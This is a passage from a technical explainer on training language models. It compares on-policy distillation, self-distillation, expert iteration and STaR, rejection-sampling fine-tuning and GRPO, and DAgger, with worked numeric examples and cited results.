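which falls to zero as the student catches up, or after 6 million frames at the latest. The Atari teachers had trained for 400 million frames. With only 10 million, QDagger's students surpassed them in 75% of runs, while students without a teacher reached about 39% of the teacher's score. When the researchers kept the weight fixed for a newer and larger student, it improved on its teacher and soon levelled off, whereas the same student with a falling weight kept improving.

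Two teachers with nearly equal scores produced students of different quality, so a teacher's score doesn't fully determine how useful the teacher is. A student that copies a teacher's behaviour can also miss part of what the teacher has learned. In a simulator for steering high-altitude balloons, a new kind of agent surpassed its teacher, which had trained for more than a month, but training the teacher's own network further worked even better. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the teacher had trained over a wider region than the simulator covers, and its network retained that experience.

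They left hard-exploration games out of their Atari tests, because a DQN learns too little there to be a useful teacher.

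## On-policy distillation in language models

R1's students trained only on text that R1 had written, so they had no examples of recovering from their own mistakes. Game researchers had eased this problem by letting the student play while the teacher rated its moves, and *on-policy distillation* does the same for language models. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token. The student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback throughout the answer instead of one score at the end. This only partly solves the credit assignment problem, though developers often present it as a solution.

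### A score for every token

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an American AI company, describes a simple version with four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to the same tokens. It writes nothing itself, so this takes a single pass through the network.
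3. Each token receives a reward of log π_T(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log π_S(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's policies, x is the prompt, yₜ is the token and y₍<t₎ is the text before it.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning update makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

Suppose the student writes a wrong answer of three tokens. The last column gives the weight GRPO would assign if two of the eight answers in the group were correct.

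| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log ratio | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.01 | −4.09 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.58 |

The log ratio is far from zero only at the second token, while the outcome reward is the same for all three. The third token might be the wrong result itself, but the teacher would also have written it after the first two.

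In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misguided phrases but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

In this version, a token's reward ignores everything that comes later. If the first token had led the student towards the second, minimising the divergence over the whole answer would require the first token to share the −4.09. Thinking Machines acknowledges that counting later rewards is more mathematically correct but found no practical benefit. Ignoring them avoids a lot of noise but also removes long-range credit assignment.

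### Forward and reverse KL

The reward in step 3 is a noisy estimate of the negative of a KL divergence. Suppose only one other token was possible at the second position, with probability 0.4 under the student and 0.99 under the teacher. The student would sample the original token 60% of the time, for a reward of −4.09, and the other token 40% of the time, for a reward of +0.91. The average reward is −2.09, which is the negative of the KL divergence from student to teacher. Researchers call this direction the *reverse KL* and the opposite direction, which SFT minimises, the *forward KL*.

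The choice matters when a student is too small to copy everything its teacher does. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by method A or method B, 49.5% of the time each, and muddles the two 1% of the time. A small student might have to settle for one of these policies:

| Student | Method A | Method B | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
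| Spreads evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL heavily penalises neglecting method B, so it favours the student that spreads its probability evenly, even though that student muddles a third of its answers. Reverse KL instead favours the student that commits to one good method.

The drawback of on-policy distillation is that the student gets scores only for what it writes. If it never tries a method that the teacher often uses, it gets no score that would teach it to use that method. Thinking Machines therefore uses SFT before on-policy distillation, because SFT can raise the probability of tokens the student would never have chosen.

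### From MiniLLM to Qwen3

Two methods from 2023 established on-policy distillation for language models. MiniLLM trained students on their own text with reverse KL. Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) is a more general form in which the teacher gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position and the developer chooses the divergence.

In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning for a smaller Qwen3 model. Both runs followed SFT on a teacher's answers. Thinking Machines cites these results:

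| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results for a tenth of the GPU hours, not counting the cost of training the teacher.

Thinking Machines then tried the method on Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. The company estimates that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, using 9 times the compute of on-policy distillation if the teacher's answers already existed and 30 times if the teacher had to generate them. No one ran the 2-million-prompt version. The comparison also uses Qwen's reinforcement learning result, so the replication confirms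 that the method works but does not independently test the tenfold saving over reinforcement learning.

In a second experiment, Thinking Machines trained a base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base. The student matched its teacher on AIME in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and the company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. Because the teacher differed from the original base only through reinforcement learning, this is strong evidence that distillation can transfer credit learned from outcomes.

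The student even came close to its teacher's AIME score after training on 5,120 answers to a single calculus problem. Most of what it learned presumably came from the teacher's probabilities, although reinforcement learning on a single problem has also worked in some experiments.

### Merging specialists

A student model can also learn from several teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the training of recent models, describes this as the approach most leading laboratories settled on that year. When developers use reinforcement learning to train one model on several skills in turn, each stage tends to weaken the skills the model learned earlier.

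DeepSeek-V4's developers instead trained a separate expert for each domain, using SFT and then GRPO. They then trained a single student on its own answers to minimise the reverse KL to these experts. Nvidia did much the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten teachers. The method's name, *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, comes from MiMo-V2-Flash. GLM-5 went through several rounds of reinforcement learning and was then distilled from an earlier checkpoint, which restored skills that had faded. According to Hugging Face, the teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model.

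In a small-scale experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to restore most of the instruction-following ability a model had lost during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and ordinary chat raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

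In these pipelines, reinforcement learning still assigns credit within each domain, but with distillation, no single network has to learn every domain through reinforcement learning. Rusu and colleagues' multi-game Atari student had the same advantage.

### What the scores measure

The log ratio measures how much the student's and teacher's probabilities for a token differ, which can be very different from how much the token affects the outcome. If the student writes "so" with probability 0.6, and the teacher gives "so" only 0.01 because it puts most of its probability on "hence", the score is −4.09, the same as for the fatal error in the three-token example. If the teacher is as likely as the student to make that fatal error, the error's score is zero.

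Atari teachers had an advantage here because their soft targets came from estimates of future reward. A language model's probabilities also reflect habits from its training text, including harmless ones that outcome training never removed. The teacher can therefore assign a much higher probability to one token than another even when the choice doesn't affect the outcome.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model using two teachers. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The student closed more than 80% of its gap to JustRL-1.5B but learned nothing useful from the larger model.

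Li and colleagues then made JustRL-1.5B the student. When its own earlier version was the teacher, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. When the 7-billion-parameter model was the teacher, it fell to about the same level, even though this teacher did better on the tests than the student. The teachers' scores pulled the student back towards the way DeepSeek's distilled models usually write. If the scores had measured each token's effect on success, they shouldn't have made the student worse.

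The larger teacher's scores distinguished correct answers from wrong ones about as well as those of JustRL-1.5B, the better teacher. When a correct answer and a wrong answer were chosen at random, the correct one had the higher average score about 75% of the time with the larger teacher and 73% with JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's token scores pulled the student in different directions and partly cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

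They conclude that on-policy distillation needs a teacher that reasons similarly to the student and has learned something new. Specialists trained with reinforcement learning from the student's own base meet both conditions, which may be why merging them works so well. A cold start can also improve a poor match by making the teacher's feedback usable. When a 1.7-billion-parameter base model struggled to learn from a 4-billion-parameter teacher, SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before distillation led to a much better final result.

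### Long answers and redundant tokens

The teacher's scores also seem to become less reliable as an answer gets longer. Li and colleagues trained students with limits of 500 to 15,000 tokens per answer and got the best results at 3,000 and 7,000. Training became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions became erratic first at the end of its answers, then progressively closer to the beginning.

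They also cut off answers of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Some of this decline would happen with any teacher, because less of the answer is left to change near the end. Still, a teacher that can hardly improve on the student from a given point is unlikely to give it much useful guidance there.

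Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, offer another explanation for why long answers add so little. They used a fixed set of 64 answers to one mathematics problem and trained students on openings of different lengths. Openings longer than 1,024 tokens brought only small additional gains. They then divided the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained on one block at a time. Training on the last block reduced the disagreement between student and teacher on that block by 91.7%, almost as large a reduction as the first block showed when students trained on it. Training on the first block alone also reduced disagreement on the other three by 46.5% to 63.9%. Yao and colleagues conclude that students can still learn from late tokens, but that what they learn is largely the same as what they can learn from earlier ones.

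These findings are compatible. The blocks ended at 4,096 tokens, well short of the lengths at which Li and colleagues' training broke down. A student can also learn to match a teacher's poor predictions, and the model trained on the last block scored lower on competition mathematics than the one trained on the first (52.6% against 56.5%).

If many scores are redundant or misleading, a student may do better with fewer of them. In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and applied the loss to only some of the tokens. Using a random 80% of them raised the student's MATH-500 score from 30.2% to 38.4%. The researchers attribute this to the student's limited capacity and at one point write that the benefit disappears when the student is as large as the teacher. However, their 4-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%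 with 30% of the tokens and 71.2% with all of them, though the difference is only seven problems.

Choosing the tokens with the largest log ratios, positive or negative, worked better than choosing the same number at random, but it can also select tokens to which both models give very low probabilities. The log ratio is 2.3 if the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, and also if the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001. In the first case the teacher would usually write the token, but in the second neither model would. When the researchers kept the 10% of tokens with the largest ratios, tokens to which both models gave at most 1% made up about a fifth of the selection but half of the total reward. Replacing them with other tokens raised the MATH-500 score from 25.6% to 38.4%.

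DIAL-OPD therefore ranks tokens by

|log(q/p)|¹⁻ᵝ · |q − p|ᵝ,

where p is the student's probability, q is the teacher's and β sets how much the plain difference counts. At β = 1, the first token in the example ranks 800 times higher than the second. With 40% of the tokens, the method beat ordinary on-policy distillation by up to 5.25 points on average over seven mathematics tests. It still selects tokens by disagreement, though, and knows nothing about whether the answer was correct.

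### Models that teach themselves from a known solution

The teacher can also be the same model with access to the solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3 models answer mathematics problems without help. A fixed copy of the original model then read each answer with a worked solution in its prompt, and the student was trained to match the copy's token probabilities. Access to the solution should make those probabilities more relevant to reaching the correct answer.

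| Average over three competitions | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| GRPO, best score | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| Self-distillation, best score | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

The smallest model gained a lot. For the two larger ones, self-distillation outscored GRPO only when the researchers used its best scores from several points in training, as they did for GRPO. Self-distillation used much less compute, generating one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

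The teacher and student often disagreed more on words such as reasoning connectives than on mathematical tokens, so Zhao, Xie and colleagues capped the contribution of any single vocabulary entry to the loss. Performance collapsed without the cap. In their experiments, forward KL also worked better than the usual reverse KL. After 50 steps, forward KL had raised the smallest model's score on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.9%, while reverse KL had raised it to 37.5%.

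Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. Across five Qwen3 and OLMo models that reason at length before answering, self-distillation lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms, which would take a model from 70% to about 58%. The more of the solution the teacher saw that the student didn't, the more accuracy fell. A larger teacher helped the students when it saw only the problem, but those gains disappeared when it also saw the solution.

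The likely reason is that a teacher with the solution has no need to reconsider its steps. Kaur and colleagues found that such a teacher penalised tokens with which the student began to reconsider a step, whereas an ordinary teacher encouraged them. Students trained with the solution-informed teacher checked their work and backtracked less often. But a student without the solution needs these habits, so the teacher's scores discouraged tokens that could have led the student to correct its answer.

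The losses were largest when the models were allowed to write very long answers. Zhao, Xie and colleagues trained on short answers generated with the student's extended reasoning turned off, and they capped the influence of stylistic tokens. These choices may have protected their models, but the modest gains at 4 and 8 billion parameters are only weak evidence that self-distillation is safe for models that already reason well.

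Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, worked out what these scores measure. Let z be the extra information the teacher sees, such as a solution or a test result. Over a whole answer y to a prompt x, the scores add up to

log P(z | x, y) − log P(z | x),

which is how much the answer makes z more predictable. If z is simply "passed", a token that cuts the model's estimated chance of passing from 50% to 5% gets log 0.1, or −2.3. This is credit in the proper sense, and it resembles the value-based feedback that Czarnecki and colleagues gave their agents. It holds only if the model's predictions with and without z fit together as one consistent set of probabilities, which training doesn't guarantee. And if z is a complete solution, the score depends on how well a token fits that solution, so it can penalise a different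 but equally valid route.

Even when z is useful, the scores can reward tokens that have little to do with the problem. On one programming task, Shen and colleagues found that an import statement and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much reward as the choice of algorithm. Their method, CREDIT, scores the same answer again with an unrelated problem in the prompt and subtracts part of the result, so tokens that would score well with any problem lose most of their reward. Self-distillation beat GRPO substantially on their science questions even without this correction, and CREDIT had the best overall results.

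### Adding outcome rewards

If the teacher's scores don't measure whether a token helped, an obvious remedy is to add a reward for the correct answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, first tried adding the distillation and reinforcement learning losses with equal weight. With on-policy distillation alone, the student improved quickly and then levelled off or declined, while with reinforcement learning alone it improved more slowly but for longer. The student trained on the equal mixture also declined late in training, perhaps because the loss kept pulling it towards the teacher. Kickstarted game agents had the same problem when the weight on their teacher stayed constant.

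Wang and colleagues therefore use the outcome to determine whether an answer becomes more likely, and the teacher only to distribute credit among its tokens. Their method first gives each answer its usual GRPO weight. If the weight is positive, the method multiplies it at each token by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, after limiting extreme ratios and rescaling the ratios so that their geometric mean is 1. If the weight is negative, every token gets the same penalty as in ordinary GRPO.

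Suppose the three-token answer had been correct, with a GRPO weight of 1.73, and the lower limit on the ratio were 0.5. The ratios 1, 0.017 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 1, then 1.26, 0.63 and 1.26 after rescaling. Multiplying by the GRPO weight gives the tokens weights of about 2.18, 1.09 and 2.18. On-policy distillation would have made the second token much less likely because the teacher gave it a low probability. Here it still becomes more likely, but gets half as much credit as each of the other tokens.

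Wang and colleagues report that this beats both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, including when student and teacher come from different model families. However, as with GRPO, the student learns nothing from a question if every answer in the group is wrong, no matter how good its teacher is. On-policy distillation would still score every token of those answers.

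## Expert iteration and self-taught reasoning

On-policy distillation needs a teacher. A learner without one can make its own demonstrations by attempting a task many times, keeping the attempts that worked and training on them as if an expert had written them. These methods resemble imitation because the training step is ordinary supervised learning, but they use outcomes to choose which attempts to copy.

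### Search as the expert in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version *expert iteration*. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. The expert is a tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations and picks the move it explored most. Each round has three steps:

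1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, and the apprentice trains to match the result.
3. The search uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to explore first, which makes the expert stronger.

The apprentice learns to match how often the search tried each move. Like the soft targets in policy distillation, these frequencies indicate which choices matter. A network trained this way was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the expert's chosen move, enough to win about 57% of games between the two. It was no better at predicting that move, with an error rate of 47.7% compared with 47.0% for the other network.

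After training to copy the plain search, the apprentice played about as well as the search did, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Using the apprentice to guide the search brought a larger gain. The guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games, whereas doubling the plain search's simulations won only 56%. Later apprentices, playing without any search, beat experts from earlier in training. The final program used no human games and won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero uses the same algorithm, which was developed independently.

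The expert's knowledge also comes from outcomes. Each simulation ends in an estimated or actual win or loss, and the search averages these results for each move. This assigns credit to individual moves, but it requires a simulator and thousands of simulations per position.

### STaR and its successors

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, replaced the search with a check of the final answer. Their Self-Taught Reasoner needs a language model, a large set of questions with known answers, and a handful of worked examples to put in the prompt. It repeats four steps:

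1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The algorithm keeps the reasoning if the answer is right.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the algorithm shows it the right answer and asks for a justification. It keeps the justification if it ends in that answer, and removes the hint from the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues call this *rationalization*.
4. The original model trains on everything kept so far in this round, and the resulting model starts the next round.

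The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted to reason and 72.5% after STaR. Fine-tuning it on the answers alone gave 60.0%, and fine-tuning GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, gave 73.0%. The gain on school mathematics was much smaller, from 3.1% to 10.7%. Rationalization added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on school mathematics. It helped most with addition, where it let the model learn to add numbers of several lengths at once. Without it, the model made little progress on longer numbers until it had mastered shorter ones.

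*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* drops the hints. In its basic form, the model answers each question many times and then trains once on the correct answers. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) kept several solutions to the same problem if they used different equations or a different order of steps.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) returned to repeated rounds of sampling and training with a method called ReST-EM, which they tested on Google's PaLM 2 models. The models attempted each competition mathematics problem 32 times and each programming problem 64 times. The researchers kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. In mathematics, the larger model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. In programming,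 a second round made the results worse, probably because the model overfit the set of only 2,342 problems.

Singh and colleagues also compared the model's own solutions with human ones, using one solution for each of about 5,000 questions. The model learned more from its own, perhaps because they were closer to what it would normally write. But when more than one solution per question was allowed, a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own. A model's own correct solutions seem to be a good replacement for human demonstrations, though a stronger model's solutions seem to be better when they are available.

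### Copying successes as a policy gradient

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes answer y to question x, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The model's success rate on the question is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y).

Reinforcement learning tries to raise J by following its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises J fastest. Because ∇π = π · ∇log π,

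∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x).

Weighting by π is the same as averaging over answers the model writes itself. With N sampled answers, the estimate is therefore

∇J ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇log π(yᵢ | x), summed over the correct answers only.

Wrong answers drop out because their reward is zero. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, the gradient is then the same as that of SFT on the correct answers, apart from its scale. Training only on correct answers is therefore a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 or 0 and no *baseline*, the average score that GRPO subtracts. Since log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, every token in a kept trace gets the same weight.

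The match is exact only for the first step, because after that the samples come from an older version of the model. For later steps, the inequality z ≥ 1 + log z gives

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ_y π_old(y | x) · r(x, y) · log( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ).

Training on the old successes raises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the success rate. Jiang and colleagues cite work that interprets SFT on filtered data this way. The bound gets looser as the model moves away from the version that generated the samples, which is one reason to collect new ones.

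The corridor shows how filtering by outcome can assign credit without scoring any single step. Suppose only the seventh and fifteenth of 20 choices matter. Out of 400 random attempts, about 100 succeed. These all have the same seventh and fifteenth choices but split roughly evenly on the other 18, so a large enough set of successes reveals which choices matter, even though no single success does. A network that copies these frequencies will always get the seventh and fifteenth choices right, choose at random elsewhere, and succeed every time.

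### What the filter loses

A question contributes nothing until the model solves it at least once. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of finding a solution in 64 samples is

1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6.2%.

Out of 1,000 such questions, about 62 would add any traces to the training set, usually one each. A 50% chance of solving a given question would take 693 attempts. For this reason, *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) criticises the usual form of rejection sampling as too coarse. GRPO does no better on these questions.

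STaR's hints address this problem but worsen another. The filter checks only the answer, so it also keeps lucky guesses. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of five-way multiple-choice questions, always answers those correctly, and guesses on the rest. The guesses succeed on 12% of all questions, so 12 of every 52 kept traces, or 23%, contain bad reasoning. When Singh and colleagues tried hints in early experiments, they got many more solutions with the right answer and the wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had a similar problem when they made sampling more random instead of using hints. On addition problems, the model's written working degenerated into nonsense and the model stopped improving.

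A second filter can remove some of these traces. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, describes using another language model to reject reasoning that is incoherent, repetitive or unsupported by the image. How well this filter works depends on the second model's judgement.

The third loss is what the model could have learned from failed attempts. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient, so with unlimited fresh samples the failures would add nothing. With only a few samples, training on just the right answers also reinforces phrases they happen to share with wrong ones, and including the failures cancels this out. These accidents would average out over many fresh samples, but SFT usually takes many steps on one fixed set. The model can also become overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often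 improves accuracy but greatly worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### Comparisons with full reinforcement learning

Early comparisons favoured expert iteration, which is simpler than PPO. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on school mathematics with both methods. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 41% after SFT on human solutions. Expert iteration raised this to 48%, and the best version of PPO raised it to 46%. Both methods needed a similar number of samples, at most about a million. Havrilla and colleagues think PPO had little chance to do better because the models hardly explored beyond the solutions they could already produce. The models were weak and the problems were easy, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

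Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, ran a closer test with stronger models. Their filtered method, RAFT, samples four new answers to each of 1,024 problems in every iteration and trains on the correct ones. RAFT++ also corrects for the samples becoming outdated within an iteration. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, here gives correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The average scores on three mathematics tests were:

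| Method | Answers used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Correct and wrong | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Correct and wrong | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Correct and wrong | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it. Training on wrong answers therefore seems to help by keeping the model's attempts varied. But it can also hurt, since REINFORCE improved most when the researchers removed questions on which every answer was wrong. GRPO ignores those questions automatically.

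In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one version of each model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, with new samples throughout. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on correct answers improved single-attempt accuracy, but the trained model did worse than the original when given more than eight attempts per problem. Training on wrong answers alone improved accuracy at nearly every number of attempts and often matched PPO and GRPO. With Qwen3-4B, it reached 94.0% on the MATH test, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, while training on correct answers alone brought no improvement.

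Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at a single token. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible next tokens and chooses the first. If the answer is correct, training raises the first token's score in proportion to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.15 and 0.10, even if one of them would also have worked. If the answer is wrong, the signs reverse, so the first token's score falls and the other two rise in proportion to their existing probabilities. Penalising failures therefore preserves alternatives that rewarding successes would make less likely.

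This works only if the model already has good alternatives. Zhu and colleagues used models that were strong in mathematics, whereas Xiong and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B to test removing questions whose sampled answers were all wrong. If that model was as accurate on its training problems as on the tests, about 57% of its groups of four answers would have contained no correct answer at the start. Ruling out one wrong answer barely narrows the search for the right one, as in the 20-choice corridor. This difference may explain why the two teams reached such different conclusions about failures, though neither tested it.

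In the most controlled comparison, rejection-sampling fine-tuning did much worse than GRPO. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 problems that involved filtering and transforming a range of whole numbers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used 192 answers per problem, all from the untrained model, and the best of nine settings for each problem set, while GRPO used one standard recipe. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

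| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| Mixed, only those sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 |

Before training, Chaudhry predicted that most of GRPO's advantage came from learning only on problems the model sometimes solves, and that giving the filtered method the same problems would therefore close most of the gap. Giving it those problems didn't help at all. Repeating the filtered method for three rounds, with new samples each time, raised its score on those problems to 70.1%, recovering about 30% of the gap.

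GRPO's advantage came mostly from hard problems, on which it scored 41% to 58%, compared with 23% to 30% for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept in the mixed training set came from hard problems, because Chaudhry, unlike Singh and colleagues, didn't limit the number kept per problem. GRPO also collected new samples 300 times and used a higher learning rate than the filtered fine-tuning run on the sometimes-solved problems. Chaudhry tested one model on one kind of puzzle and presents the result as being about this recipe, not filtered copying in general.

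Xiong and colleagues' filtered method, which used new samples in every iteration and about 860,000 problems, nearly matched GRPO. Most of the difference between the two studies could therefore come from how fresh and varied the samples were. But three rounds of new samples closed less than a third of the gap in Chaudhry's study, so nobody yet knows how much of the rest comes from learning from failures.

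Developers often combine reinforcement learning with training on filtered traces, as DeepSeek did for R1. The developers of Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 collected about a million filtered traces from a model trained with reinforcement learning, used them to retrain an earlier checkpoint, and then began a second round of reinforcement learning. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation model, justifies using both methods on the grounds that GRPO makes poor use of rare correct answers, which a filter can save for reuse. The gains were uneven, and in some product areas the accuracy of the top recommendation stayed the same or fell.

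### Imitation or reinforcement learning

The update in these methods is imitation, but what the model learns comes from outcomes. This becomes clear if the filter is removed. If a model trains on all its own answers, right and wrong, the average gradient at the first step is

Σ_y π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, a model has nothing to learn from copying itself. Any systematic improvement has to come from the check that separates successes from failures, or in Hex from the wins and losses that the search counts. As a way of learning credit, expert iteration is therefore a simple form of reinforcement learning, and its successes are not evidence that copying can replace outcome training.

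The classification also helps predict where the method will fail. A model that copies its own successes isn't limited by a teacher's ability, but it must sometimes succeed before it can learn. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was too weak to start learning this way, even on addition.

A developer can truthfully say that a model received only supervised fine-tuning even when a checker selected every training example. That training still favours whatever passes the checker, including bad habits that don't make an answer wrong.

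## Whether copying errors grow with task length

Even rare copying errors add up over a long task. If a student has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps 0.7% of the time. Researchers disagree about whether a student trained on 500-step demonstrations would still make mistakes at this rate, and whether it could recover from them.

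### The classical argument

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of copying errors can grow with the square of the horizon. Behaviour cloning trains the student only in states that the expert visits. Suppose the student disagrees with the expert in a share ε of those states, and the task has H steps, each costing at most 1. The student's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to

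H² · ε.

One factor of H arises because a longer task has more steps at which the student can make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil every step that follows. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple version in which a student that makes one mistake fails every remaining step. At an error rate of 0.1%, the student fails 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

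In some problems, copying errors do compound over the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one output at a time. The program is wrong 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous output, but makes about 29 mistakes in 100 outputs when it has to rely on its own previous output.

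### Labels for the student's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the student trains on the recording.
2. The student performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. A new student trains on these labels together with all the earlier data.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the best student so far is kept.

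On-policy distillation is a close relative, with the teacher's token probabilities in place of the expert's labels.

Over H steps, DAgger's extra cost is at most about u · H · ε, where ε is the student's error rate in the states it reaches itself and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. Thus u measures *recoverability*. If the expert could always undo a mistake at a cost of 3, a student with a 1% error rate would lose at most about 15 over 500 steps. The classical bound for behaviour cloning is 2,500, which is more than the whole task can cost. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u is as large as H, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

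Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. A student trained only on a human's laps didn't improve with more of them, because they were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from mistakes. The DAgger student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

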